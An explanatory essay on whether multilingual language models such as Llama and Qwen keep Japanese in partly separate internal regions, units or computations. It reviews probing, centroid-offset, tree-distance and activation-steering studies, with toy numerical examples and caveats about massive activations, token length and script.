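# Do multilingual language models process Japanese and other distant languages through partly separate internal channels?

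## What a separate internal channel would be, and why Japanese is a test case

A multilingual language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network that processes and produces text in many languages with one set of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Any division between languages inside the model arises during training rather than by engineers' design, so researchers have to look for it afterwards. Japanese is a good test case because its grammar and script are far from those of English. Researchers can ask whether such a distant language gets some internal processing of its own, and how that would coexist with whatever all the languages share.

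### How a model handles a sentence

The model first cuts text into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary. A token can be a common word, part of a rarer word, or sometimes a single character. Each token becomes a vector (a long list of numbers), which then passes through a stack of layers. The token's vector after a given layer is called its hidden state. *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (Martins and Dunn, 2026) uses Llama 3.2 1B as its test case, a small Meta model with 16 layers and 2,048 numbers in each hidden state. "Early", "middle" and "late" layers mean roughly the first, second and last third of the stack.

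A layer does not replace the vector it receives; it adds to it. Leaving out some rescaling, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the step like this, with h(ℓ) for the hidden state after layer ℓ:

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attention(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)

The running sum is called the residual stream. Japanese tokens start out with different vectors from English ones, and that difference stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it or adds enough to outweigh it. Some separation between languages is therefore the default, and any convergence needs an explanation.

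Of the two added terms, attention moves information between tokens. Each attention head computes how much weight a token should give to the tokens before it, then adds a weighted mix of their contents. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on one token at a time. It multiplies the hidden state by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to the original size. Each number that comes out of the nonlinear function is the activation of one neuron. The neuron's input weights, in the first matrix, determine what it responds to, and its output weights, in the second, determine the direction in which it changes the hidden state. After the last layer, an output layer turns the hidden state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

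A language model is trained to predict the next token across a large body of text, with a small correction to its weights after each batch of errors. *Multilinguality of Large Language Models From a Structural Perspective* (Sakajo, Sakai and colleagues, 2026) notes that English dominates the training data of most models. Llama 3.2 1B officially supports eight languages, not including Japanese, although it was trained on many more. When a model has little text in a language, it gains a lot by reusing what it learned from English. But where that language's grammar works differently, the reused computations may give wrong predictions. The imbalance also complicates every comparison between languages, because if Japanese looks unusual inside a model, the cause could be its grammar, its script, or the smaller amount of Japanese training text.

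### Japanese, and its two useful neighbours

Japanese puts the verb at the end. Dryer's chapter *Order of Subject, Object and Verb* in the World Atlas of Language Structures (WALS) gives the example *John ga tegami o yon-da*, literally "John SUBJECT letter OBJECT read-PAST", or "John read the letter". A model that predicts from left to right reaches the verb before the object in English, but in Japanese it has to retain information about both nouns until the verb appears.

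The case particles *ga* and *o* follow a noun and mark its role, which English mostly signals by position. Words for "in" or "to" also come after the noun, as in *nihon ni* ("Japan in"), so Dryer's *Order of Adposition and Noun Phrase* classes Japanese as postpositional. An attention head that identifies English subjects by their place before the verb would need another cue in Japanese.

In Japanese, relative clauses come before the noun they describe. "The person who read the letter" is *tegami o yon-da hito*, "letter OBJECT read-PAST person". The phrase has no word corresponding to "who", and since Japanese often drops subjects, everything before *hito* could be a complete sentence on its own.

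Japanese verbs do not agree with their subjects in person or number. English has "I read" but "John reads", while Japanese uses the same verb form in *watashi ga yomu* and *John ga yomu*. The part of a model that produces the English *-s* therefore has no equivalent ending to produce in Japanese. This is one reason agreement makes a good test, and *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) includes both languages with no overt agreement and languages with rich agreement.

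Japanese also differs from English in its writing system. Dryer's sentence is written ジョンが手紙を読んだ, without spaces. The name is in katakana, a syllabic script used largely for foreign words. The particles and the verb ending are in hiragana, the other syllabic script. "Letter" and the stem of "read" are in kanji, characters of Chinese origin. A tokenizer whose vocabulary comes mainly from English text tends to keep common English words whole and split Japanese into characters or even fragments of characters. Sakajo and colleagues stress that tokens therefore carry different amounts of meaning in different languages. Comparing a Japanese sentence with its translation token by token makes little sense, so many studies average over all the tokens of a sentence or take only the last one.

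Korean and Chinese each share part of this profile:

| | English | Japanese | Korean | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic order | subject–verb–object | subject–object–verb | subject–object–verb | subject–verb–object |
| Adpositions | before the noun | after the noun | after the noun | no single dominant order |
| Relative clause | after the noun | before the noun | before the noun | before the noun |
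| Verb agrees with subject | partly | no | no | no |
| Script | Latin | kanji and two kana sets | Hangul | Chinese characters |

If a model groups Japanese with Korean, similar grammar is the likelier reason, whereas a grouping with Chinese suggests that the shared characters are responsible. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because Chinese resembles Japanese in more than script. Both languages put relative clauses before the noun and lack grammatical agreement. They also share a good deal of vocabulary, though the meanings sometimes differ. For example, 手紙 means "letter" in Japanese but "toilet paper" in Chinese.

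### Putting a number on distance

To say that Japanese is "far" from English, researchers usually turn to URIEL, a database that describes each language as a vector of yes/no features, and to its query tool lang2vec. The features cover syntax, phonology and sound inventory, with family and location kept separately. The typological distance between two languages comes from the angle between their vectors u and v:

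distance(u, v) = (2/π) · arccos( u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖) )

The result ranges from 0 for vectors that point the same way to 1 for vectors with no feature in common. URIEL's documentation is ambiguous about the formula. Toossi, Huai and colleagues (2024), in *A Reproducibility Study on Quantifying Language Similarity*, identified this one by testing the candidates. It reproduced about 93% of the published syntactic distances.

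A toy version with six features shows how a missing value can change the distance. The features are SOV, SVO, postpositions, prepositions, relative clause before noun, and noun before relative clause. Japanese and Korean are both (1,0,1,0,1,0), so the distance between them is 0. English is (0,1,0,1,0,1), at distance 1 from both. Chinese has no value for adpositions. Toossi and colleagues found that URIEL in effect turns missing values into zeros, which makes Chinese (0,1,0,0,1,0) and puts it 0.73 from both Japanese and English. If Chinese is instead coded as having prepositions, its distance to English drops to 0.54.

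Blanks are common in the real database, where 31% of the languages have no typological data. *URIEL+* (Khan, Shipton and colleagues, 2024) presents a successor with more sources, morphological features and proper methods for estimating missing values. It also corrects some errors. The old database gave Croatian and Serbian a syntactic distance of 0.71, larger than the 0.46 between English and French, while the new one gives Croatian and Serbian a distance of 0. Gaps should be less of a problem for major languages such as Japanese, since most of the missing data concerns little-documented languages.

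Even with good data, the general typological score is an imperfect fit for a text-only model. It counts phonology, which the model can't access directly, and leaves out script, which is fully present in the model's input. Papers also scale the score differently. Sakajo and colleagues use 1/π instead of the 2/π in the formula above, so their values are half as large.

### Three things "channel" can mean

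A separate channel for Japanese could be a region of activation space, which has one axis for each number in a hidden state vector. The hidden states for Japanese text would then occupy their own region. The channel could also be a set of units that are active mainly on Japanese. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) uses "unit" for a single neuron or a sparse feature, which is a direction that a second network extracts from the activations. An attention head or a larger sub-network could also serve as a unit. Finally, the channel could be a computation, a series of steps from input to output that the model uses only for Japanese. Researchers usually test for this by intervening on the model. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) counts a mechanism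 as shared if an intervention developed on one language still works on another.

People slide between these meanings all the time, and they shouldn't, because each can hold without the others.

Suppose every Japanese hidden state equals the English hidden state for the same content plus a fixed vector, and no neuron or attention head in the following layers responds to that vector. Japanese hidden states then occupy their own region, perfectly separated from the English ones, but the same units carry out the same steps for both languages.

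A neuron that is active only on Japanese is a dedicated unit by any measure of selectivity. But if its output weights are close to zero, it barely changes the hidden state, and the model's output doesn't depend on it.

A model could have a computation used only for Japanese without having any Japanese-only neurons, because neurons are often polysemantic, which Barez and colleagues explain as one neuron responding to several unrelated concepts. For example, a Japanese-only computation for finding the object of a verb could use neurons that each also respond to English, in a combination that English text never produces. A search for Japanese-only neurons would then find none. The hidden states for the two languages would need to differ only in the few directions that carry this computation, so the regions they occupy could still overlap almost entirely.

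Even the term "region" is ambiguous, because a hidden state's location and the language decoded from it are separate measurements. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026) observe in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* that a hidden state can lie closest to one language's cluster and still yield words of another language when one applies the model's output layer to it.

### Readable is not the same as used

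Suppose a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property from hidden states, can tell Japanese from English at layer 8 almost every time. Language identity is then present at layer 8, but later layers may not depend on it. Barez and colleagues warn of "leftover" information from earlier processing that later steps never access. Such information can easily accumulate in the residual stream because each layer only adds to it.

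*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) showed that a probe can detect information that a model doesn't need for its predictions. In BERT, an older English model, a probe detected where phrases begin with 85% accuracy, but erasing that information did not harm word prediction. Erasing parts of speech, however, cut word-prediction accuracy from 94% to 62%. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) makes the same argument against more recent work with linear probes.

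Showing that a model uses a particular unit requires intervening on the model. Ablation means switching the unit off to see what the model can no longer do. An unchanged output does not prove that the unit was unused, because the model may hold the same information elsewhere. Activation patching means copying activations from one run of the model into another to see which outputs change.

### Three positions, and what each predicts for Japanese

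A multilingual model could use shared processing, language-specific subsystems, or a mixture of the two (Cui, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*).

If a model processes languages separately, Japanese should occupy its own region of the model's representation space at every layer. Once the average offset between the languages is subtracted, a Japanese sentence should be no closer to its English translation than to an unrelated English sentence. Ablating the units that matter for Japanese should impair the model's Japanese but not its English, and an intervention developed on English should have no effect in Japanese.

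The best-known rival view is that languages converge in the middle layers. Text enters in a language-specific form, the middle layers work in a shared semantic space where sentences with the same meaning correspond across languages, and the late layers turn the result back into the required language. Supporters disagree about whether that space is effectively English or a space of concepts biased toward English. Martins and Dunn explain that this view implies clear language clusters in the first and last layers, with more overlap and a less accurate language classifier in the middle. In its strongest form, the view also implies that Japanese should be as thoroughly merged with English in the middle layers as French is, and that neurons selective for Japanese should be confined to the first and last layers.

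The mixed position is that models have a shared core and language-specific parts that vary in size. If so, parallel sentences (translations of one another) should correspond in the middle layers, but some secondary structure, or organisation by language, should remain after accounting for the shared content. Japanese should have more of it than a language close to English, such as German. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) partly fits this picture. It reports that Japanese and Korean do not fully converge into the shared space even in the middle layers. Interventions should carry over from English to Japanese where the two grammars serve the same function, and weaken or fail where they don't.

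Nearly any result short of the extremes fits this last position, so it is testable only if its defender says what the leftover structure depends on. If it depends on grammar, Japanese should group with Korean. If it depends on script, Japanese should be closer to Chinese, and rewriting it in Latin letters should change which units respond. If it comes mostly from a shortage of Japanese text, continued pre-training (training a finished model further on Japanese) should shrink the gap, even though the grammar and script stay the same.

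## Where Japanese sentences lie in a model's activation space

In a toy model, each hidden state has only two numbers, the first for language and the second for meaning. English *cat* is at (3, 1) and *dog* is at (3, −1), while Japanese *neko* ("cat") is at (−3, 1) and *inu* ("dog") is at (−3, −1). *Cat* is 2 units from *dog* but 6 units from *neko*, so distance alone groups the words by language rather than meaning.

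The centroid of a language is the average of its vectors, here (3, 0) for English and (−3, 0) for Japanese. Subtracting each language's centroid from its own word vectors puts *cat* and *neko* both at (0, 1), and *dog* and *inu* both at (0, −1). So a language can occupy a separate region of the space and still arrange meanings in the same way as other languages.

Most studies use cosine similarity rather than distance:

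cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. *Cat* and *dog* score 0.8, while *cat* and *neko* score −0.8. After each language's mean vector is subtracted, the scores become −1 and 1. Centring the vectors therefore reverses the conclusion about which pair is more similar.

Subtracting centroids is a useful test because it doesn't always bring translations together. If the space had a third axis, and Japanese used it for meaning instead of the second, *neko* could be at (−3, 0, 1) and *inu* at (−3, 0, −1). Subtracting the centroids would then leave *cat* at (0, 1, 0), equally far from *neko* and *inu*. We would expect this result if a model handled the two languages separately.

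*Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation* (2026) applies the test to NLLB-200, a translation model, using 101 basic concepts in 135 languages. After one global mean was subtracted from all the vectors, the average cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity) between translations of a concept was 0.574. Subtracting each language's own mean reduced this to 0.411, whereas in the toy model it would have fallen to 0. Fixed offsets between languages therefore explain only part of the gap between translations in NLLB-200. Training on translation also encourages a shared map more strongly than training a general language model does.

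### Japanese and Korean stop short of English

The most direct study of Japanese is *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis*, by Hinata Tezuka and Naoya Inoue. They ran 1,000 questions in English, Japanese, Korean, Dutch and Italian, all translations of one another, through LLaMA3-8B, Mistral-7B and Aya Expanse-8B, which each have 32 layers. They recorded the hidden state of each question's last token after every layer. They plotted these vectors using principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the points vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation.

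In the early layers, Japanese and Korean form their own clusters, far from English. They move towards English in the middle layers without fully merging with it, and separate again in the final layers. Dutch and Italian stay close to English throughout. The pattern is much the same in all three models.

The separation of Japanese in the two-dimensional plot is real, because projecting points onto fewer dimensions never moves them further apart. The overlap of Dutch and Italian with English is less certain, since they could still differ from it along any of the thousands of directions the plot leaves out. Martins and Dunn find language-specific organisation in every layer, even among Portuguese, Spanish and French.

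Using the last token's hidden state may exaggerate the distance between the clusters. The last token is a natural choice because it is the only one with access to the whole sentence in a left-to-right model, but its hidden state is also used to predict what comes next. A Japanese question typically ends in a verb or a particle such as *ka*, while an English one often ends in a noun. Some of the gap could therefore come from differences in the final word, and Korean would be affected in the same way.

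Tezuka and Inoue support the plots with several measurements. The cosine similarity between language centroids rises towards the middle layers and falls again at the end. They also compared the similarity of true translations with that of mismatched sentence pairs, and found the largest difference in the middle layers. This comparison is more informative than raw similarity. In the toy model, *cat* and *neko* score −0.8, which on its own would suggest that they don't match at all, but *cat* and *inu* score −1, so the correct pair is still the more similar one.

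The same study's nearest-neighbour test compares the five English sentences closest to a given English sentence with the five Japanese sentences closest to its translation, and counts how many correspond. Agreement with English peaks in the middle layers for all four languages, and tends to be higher for Dutch and Italian than for Japanese and Korean.

The peak is good evidence that the model arranges English and Japanese sentences similarly. Tezuka and Inoue interpret it as translations converging on similar locations, but the test doesn't measure the distance from an English sentence to a Japanese one. It compares two lists of neighbours, one within each language. Those lists could match perfectly even if the Japanese cluster were far from the English one, or if the model used different axes for meaning in Japanese, as in the three-axis example.

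A similar arrangement doesn't require shared processing either. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compares models that each learned a single language and share no weights. It uses CKA, which measures how similarly two sets of vectors are arranged, ignoring rotation. In the last layer, the English and Japanese models score 0.76 on matched text and 0.26 on randomly paired text. On matched text, English and German score 0.81, and English and Chinese 0.73. Text in any language describes much the same world, which is apparently enough to produce a similar arrangement. Neighbour agreement inside one multilingual model therefore can't show that English and Japanese share any units or computations.

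Tezuka and Inoue also counted how many dimensions they needed to capture 95% of the variation in each language's hidden states. The count is low in the first and last few layers, particularly for Japanese and Korean, and higher in the middle. They conclude that each language occupies its own compact region in the early and late layers.

This evidence is weaker than it seems because the formula uses raw hidden states without subtracting the centroid, so it counts the offset as variation. If English *cat* and *dog* were at (10, 1) and (10, −1), the language axis alone would account for 99% of the total. A large offset can therefore make a language look compact even if its meanings vary widely. Frequent endings such as *ka* would lower the Japanese count further, because identical tokens have nearly identical hidden states in the first layers.

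English also moves from layer to layer, which complicates the picture of other languages converging on it. Tezuka and Inoue traced the English centroid from layer 1 to layer 10 and found that it follows a curved path. They therefore computed a new target point for each layer when they searched for transfer neurons, which push hidden states from one region towards another. They assumed that the shared space is centred on English, so they measured how close Japanese comes to English but didn't test whether the languages meet somewhere else.

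Results from other models are mixed. In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave grade-school maths problems in 11 languages to R1-Qwen-32B, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They compared the hidden state at the last token of the reasoning with its English counterpart. Chinese and Russian were closer to English than Japanese was. An unfamiliar script alone can't explain this, because neither Chinese nor Russian uses the Latin alphabet. Liu and colleagues point to training resources, classing Japanese as mid-resource and the other two as high-resource. Word order would explain the result equally well. The 11 languages don't include Korean. The comparison also uses raw cos similarities, so a constant offset shared by the Japanese hidden states could account for the result too.

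A study of two smaller models that predict text from left to right, mGPT and BLOOM, contradicts the idea that languages converge in the middle layers. Basirat (2025), in *Multilingual Learning Strategies in Multilingual Large Language Models*, measured how far the distribution of each language's hidden states diverges from that of English, using 1,000 parallel sentences in 21 languages, including Japanese. In both models, the divergence starts low and peaks in the middle layers. Near the final layer, the languages move strongly towards English in mGPT but diverge sharply in BLOOM.

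Part of the conflict may come from the measure, KL divergence. For two bell-shaped clouds of equal spread, it equals the squared distance between their centres divided by twice the squared spread. Halving the spread therefore quadruples the divergence, even if the centres stay put and every sentence still matches its translation. So a peak in the middle layers could mean that the languages move apart or that each one's cloud tightens. The models also differ. Basirat chose models trained on many languages, with 1.3 and 1.7 billion parameters, and the curves average over languages. BLOOM's training languages don't include Japanese. The study is a good reason not to assume that languages converge in the middle layers of every multilingual model, but it is weak evidence about Japanese in the larger ones.

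### A similarity of 0.9 for every language

Sakajo and colleagues found that Japanese sentences seem to lie close to their English translations rather than in a separate region. They ran 997 parallel sentences through two multilingual models, Gemma3 4B and Qwen3 8B, and averaged the hidden states of all the tokens in each sentence. In the middle layers, the cosine similarity to English was close to 0.9 for all seven other languages, including Japanese.

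Neither was Jinghpaw, a language of northern Myanmar. Gemma3 4B's translations from Jinghpaw into English score 1.22 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 21.31 for Japanese. If a language that the model can hardly translate also reaches about 0.9, that score can't be measuring a shared understanding of the sentence.

The toy model shows how such numbers can arise. If all four words are given a third coordinate of 30, *cat* and *neko* have a cosine similarity of 0.980, *cat* and *inu* 0.978, and *cat* and *dog* 0.998. The languages are as separate as before, but the large shared coordinate brings all the similarities close to 1.

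Real models contain such values, known as massive activations. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) compares the directions that represent negation in different languages and reports an average similarity of 0.960 in Gemma3 4B. A single dimension substantially inflates that figure, so the study sets that dimension to zero before making any comparison. The same correction changes the averages for Qwen and Llama models by at most 0.002.

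Qwen has a related problem at the level of tokens. In Qwen3 4B, according to *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), the token that carries the massive activation keeps nearly the same hidden state whatever the input. In left-to-right models, this is often the first token. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports that averaging over all tokens gave similarities of about 1.0 even for random pairs of words, and that the first token had to be left out to get a usable measure. Sakajo and colleagues' formula also averages over all tokens.

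Sentence length also affects similarity, because averaging over more tokens pulls a sentence's vector closer to the direction all tokens share, as *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) points out. The same sentence can take 1.5 to 5 times as many tokens in some languages as in English, so a language the tokenizer supports poorly may gain similarity for reasons unrelated to meaning. The figure of 0.9 is compatible with a Japanese region that is close to English or quite distinct from it.

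### Trees that ignore the offset

Sakajo and colleagues consider the averages too coarse, and their main measure compares how the tokens within a sentence relate to one another. It uses a method from *StructLens* (Sakajo, Hudi and colleagues, 2026) that turns a sentence's hidden states into a tree. The similarity between two tokens is 1/(1 + d), where d is the distance between their hidden states. Each token after the first attaches to the most similar earlier token.

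Suppose a sentence has four tokens whose hidden states lie along a line at 0, 4, 5 and 1. The second token attaches to the first, the only earlier token. The third and fourth each attach to the nearest earlier token, which is the second for the third token and the first for the fourth. The first token then has two branches, one of which continues from the second token to the third. Tokens at 0, 1, 2 and 3 would instead form a single chain.

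The tree-edit distance is the smallest number of insertions and deletions that turns one tree into the other. Changing a token's label doesn't count as a step, so only the shape matters. Here, deleting the fourth token and reinserting it at the end of the chain takes two steps, and dividing by the number of tokens in the longer sentence gives 0.5. A link means only that two hidden states are close together, so these trees are not grammatical analyses.

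In Gemma3 4B and Qwen3 8B, German, Japanese, Chinese and Indonesian are all close to English, with Japanese about as close as German. Aranese (a variety of Occitan), Guarani and Jinghpaw are further away. Sakajo and colleagues attribute this division to training resources, and the position of Jinghpaw supports their explanation over ones based on grammar or script. Jinghpaw is the furthest from English, even though it uses the Latin alphabet and has the same basic word order as Japanese, with adpositions after the noun and relative clauses before it. If grammar or script determined the distance, Jinghpaw should be no further from English than Japanese is.

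Sentence length is a simpler explanation, though. Turning a short tree into a longer one takes at least one insertion for each extra token, so the difference in length sets a minimum distance between two trees, whatever their shapes. English sentences average 27.0 tokens in Gemma3 4B. The last column below gives a rough minimum, calculated from the average lengths that Sakajo and colleagues report.

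| Language | Basic order | Script | Average tokens | Minimum tree distance from English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | SVO | Chinese characters | 29.4 | 0.08 |
| Indonesian | SVO | Latin | 30.6 | 0.12 |
| Japanese | SOV | kanji and kana | 32.3 | 0.17 |
| German | mixed | Latin | 35.1 | 0.23 |
| Aranese | SVO | Latin | 45.9 | 0.41 |
| Guarani | SVO | Latin | 51.1 | 0.47 |
| Jinghpaw | SOV | Latin | 54.5 | 0.51 |

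The two groups appear in these minimum values alone, and Aranese and Jinghpaw are the nearest and furthest of the low-resource languages, as in the measured distances. Dividing by the longer length doesn't remove the effect. Training data may still be the ultimate cause, because the tokenizer's vocabulary also comes from text in which some languages are rare. But in that case much of the difference would arise when the tokenizer splits the sentence, before the first layer, and would reveal little about how the layers organise it. In Olmo3 7B, a model trained mainly on English, the distances to all other languages are about equal. Sakajo and colleagues likewise report the extra length of the low-resource languages for the multilingual models.

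For Japanese, the more important point is what the trees leave out. Sakajo and colleagues write each token's hidden state as the sentence average plus a deviation:

h(i) = h̄ + δ(i)

The distance between two tokens is then ‖δ(i) − δ(j)‖, because the average cancels. Adding the same vector, of any length, to every Japanese token leaves every tree unchanged, so the trees cannot show the kind of separation that Tezuka and Inoue found. Japanese tokens could lie in a distant region and still be arranged relative to one another much as the tokens of a German sentence are. The two studies used different models and sentences, but the same models and sentences could have produced both results.

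The same limitation affects what one can learn from extra training on Japanese. Sakajo and colleagues compared Qwen3 8B with Qwen3 Swallow, a version of it further pre-trained on Japanese. Swallow predicts Japanese better, with a perplexity of 14.1 instead of 17.8 (lower is better). The trees changed more for Japanese sentences than for English or Chinese ones, but the tree distance between Japanese and English stayed the same.

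That distance should have shrunk if a shortage of Japanese text kept the two languages apart, but it had little room to shrink because Japanese was already as close to English as German was. The trees also would not have changed if the training had moved the whole Japanese region towards English or away from it. The experiment therefore shows that more Japanese text reorganises Japanese sentences internally, but not what it does to the region they occupy.

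### Changing language by moving the hidden state

The idea that languages differ largely by an offset predates current models. In *The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations*, Chang, Tu and Bergen (2022) examined 88 languages in XLM-R, a 12-layer model that fills in missing words. For each language, they computed the mean of its hidden states, called the centroid, and the main directions in which those states vary, typically 335 of a possible 768. Together these define a flat region, or subspace, through the centroid.

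They then moved hidden states to the nearest point in a subspace and measured how much worse the model's predictions became. The predictions worsened only a little when a language's hidden states were moved into its own subspace, but a lot when they were moved into another language's. When the other subspace was shifted to pass through the first language's centroid, the predictions worsened only moderately in the middle layers. After centring, the average difference between two languages in layers 6 to 11 was equivalent to a rotation of less than five degrees.

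Chang and colleagues distinguish language-sensitive axes, along which the languages' centroids differ, from language-neutral ones. Along the neutral axes, nouns, verbs and adjectives separate in roughly the same way across languages, and so do token positions. Along the sensitive axes, languages cluster loosely by family in the middle layers and more by script near the input and output. The toy model is a small version of this scheme. It is less clear how well the scheme fits Japanese, because 52 of the 88 languages are Indo-European, and Chang and colleagues warn that their averages may overstate how similar languages are.

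Chang and colleagues also tested whether the offset affects the output. When they added the difference between two languages' centroids to the hidden states of one, the model began to predict words of the other. Adding this difference and also moving the states into the other language's subspace raised the share of predicted tokens from the target language from 10% to 47%, and lowered the share from the original language from 75% to 21%. This suggests that later layers use the offset to predict words.

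The same approach works on newer models, including in Japanese. *Language Lives in Sparse Dimensions* (2025) tests whether a small part of the residual stream is enough to control the output language. The method averages the hidden states of just 50 sentences at a middle layer and at the last layer, then picks the 400 dimensions, out of 4,096 or 5,120, that change most between the two. A second version picks the dimensions in which Japanese and English differ most at the last layer.

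The test prompt asked for a translation of an English sentence into "a target language" without naming one. At one middle layer, the intervention overwrote only the 400 chosen dimensions with scaled Japanese averages. Llama2-13B then produced Japanese output about 92% of the time, Llama2-7B 76.5% and Llama3.1-8B up to 81%. In all three models, Japanese was the hardest of the five languages to induce. The translations were rough, with BLEU scores of about 9 to 11 in the better setting for each model, but much of the meaning survived even though the intervention set a tenth of the hidden state to fixed values. In Llama2-7B, the same dimensions worked at most of the middle layers, as long as the new values were larger in later layers.

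This is a channel in the sense of a region of activation space. A hidden state's position along certain dimensions determines the output language, while the other dimensions carry most of the content. However, all the input was in English, so the experiment tests only how the model produces Japanese and can't show whether it uses the same dimensions to interpret a Japanese sentence.

Japanese also shares many of its 400 dimensions with other languages. In Llama2-7B, it shares 193 with Chinese, 113 with German and 88 with French, while random choice would give an overlap of about 39 with each. Some of the excess probably comes from the selection method, which compares two layers within one language and so also picks up dimensions that change for every language. That can't easily explain why the overlap with Chinese is so much larger. Script is the natural explanation, because the dimensions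 help to select output tokens and many Japanese and Chinese tokens are the same characters. Korean would be a good check, since its grammar is similar to that of Japanese but it doesn't share the characters. However, it is not among the five languages tested.

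## How much language identity can be decoded at each layer

Adding an offset to a model's hidden states can switch its output to Japanese, so the offset carries information about language that later layers use. Probing tests how well a simple classifier can identify a sentence's language from the hidden states at each layer. If languages converge in the middle layers, the classifier should be less accurate there than in the first and last layers.

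### Training a probe, and checking what it has learned

To probe a layer, researchers run labelled sentences through the model, save the layer's hidden states and train a small classifier on them. The model's own weights stay fixed. A linear probe has a weight vector w and a constant b for each language, and scores a hidden state h like this:

score(language) = w · h + b

The probe predicts the language with the highest score. Researchers train a new probe for each layer and measure its accuracy on sentences left out of its training. With five equally common languages, random guessing would be 20% accurate.

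Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that a probe can reach high accuracy either because the hidden states encode the property or because the probe has learned the task on its own. For example, if the hidden states identify each word, a probe for parts of speech could memorise that *yomu* is a verb and *hito* is a noun.

Hewitt and Liang's control task measures a probe's capacity to memorise. It gives each word a random part of speech, which the word keeps in every sentence. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

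Hewitt and Liang tested this on ELMo, an older English model. A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random ones, a gap (or selectivity) of 26.0 points. A probe with an extra hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was 4.5. The control can also change which layer looks better. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest this is because word identity is easier to read from the first layer.

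Control accuracy may depend on the hidden states as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises this problem after its prompt-based probe reached 74.5% on a control task. That score would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

The usual control, which gives each sentence a random label, helps little with language identity. No probe could predict random labels for new sentences, so any successful language probe would look highly selective. The bigger concern is that the probe relies on surface cues. Nearly every Japanese sentence contains kana, which no other major language uses, so a probe that detects kana will identify Japanese correctly almost every time. A more useful control tests the probe on the same tokens surrounded by text in different languages.

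### Over 200 languages in a small Llama model

Martins and Dunn trained a linear classifier on each of the 16 layers of Llama 3.2 1B, using 5,000 sentences in each of about 200 languages and averaging the hidden states of each sentence's tokens. They report F1, which combines the share of a language's sentences that are classified correctly with the share of predictions of that language that are correct. The average F1 is 0.91 at layer 1, 0.90 at layers 2 to 4, and 0.88 or 0.89 at every later layer. It is 0.88 at both layer 8 and the last layer, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that language identity fades in the middle layers and then returns.

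The published scores cover ten individual languages, not including Japanese. Thai scores 0.99 or 1.00 at every layer, while Hindi never scores above 0.77. No other language in the data uses the Thai script, whereas the classifier confuses Hindi with other languages written in Devanagari. Japanese would probably score close to Thai because of its kana, but that score would reveal little about how the model handles Japanese grammar.

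In another experiment, Martins and Dunn took 400,000 sentences from the European Parliament, each in Portuguese, Spanish and French, and checked which language's centroid each sentence was closest to. They first rescaled every dimension so that a few huge values could not dominate the result, as they can with raw cosine similarity. In layers 1, 8 and 16, about 99% of sentences were closest to their own language's centroid. The lowest figure at any layer was 96.5%, for Spanish at layer 2.

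They conclude that language organises the hidden states more than content does. But each centroid is an average over thousands of sentences and has no particular content, so the test doesn't compare the effects of language and content. Even in the earlier two-number toy model, where meanings correspond perfectly across languages, every word is closest to its own language's centroid. Averaging over tokens also favours language, because all the tokens in a sentence share a language, while the differences between words partly cancel out.

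Their most informative experiment for separating language from surface cues used 70 strings that are valid in both Portuguese and Spanish, such as *Este documento será publicado esta semana* ("This document will be published this week"). They put a short French sentence before each string and measured only the hidden states of the string itself, so any French signal had to come from the preceding sentence. The share of strings closest to the French centroid was 15.5% at layer 1, 45% at layer 2, 42% at layer 3, 94% at layer 4 and 99% or 100% at layers 5 to 8. Without the French sentence, the share was zero at all eight layers.

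The model carries language identity from one token to another, and takes about four layers to do so fully. The late layers are harder to interpret, since at layer 15 every string was closest to the French centroid, whatever came before it. The experiment included only Romance languages, but a Japanese version could use strings that are also valid Chinese, such as 大学生活 ("university life").

### A jump of 76 points in one layer

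In *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs*, Kim and Lee (2025) trained probes on all 268 layers across six models to distinguish English, Spanish, French, German and Chinese, using only the hidden state at the last position. Accuracy was close to chance at layer 0, which holds the token vectors before any processing, and rose by an average of 76.4 percentage points at layer 1. Kim and Lee conclude that the first layer separates the languages.

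The scores at layer 0 suggest that the probe may simply have received the same input for every sentence. In Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy was exactly 20% for every language. In OpenMath2-8B, it was 0% for Spanish and Chinese, 20% for English, and 40% for French and German. Scores like these would arise if the probe guessed one language for all sentences in each run and the results were averaged over five runs. The last position may have held the same token each time, such as an end marker. That token can't have been a full stop, because Chinese uses a different one.

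Layer 1 is the first layer where attention can bring information from the rest of the sentence to the last position. The jump would then show when language identity reaches that position, even though the other tokens' vectors differed between languages from the start. An average over all tokens would probably show no such jump.

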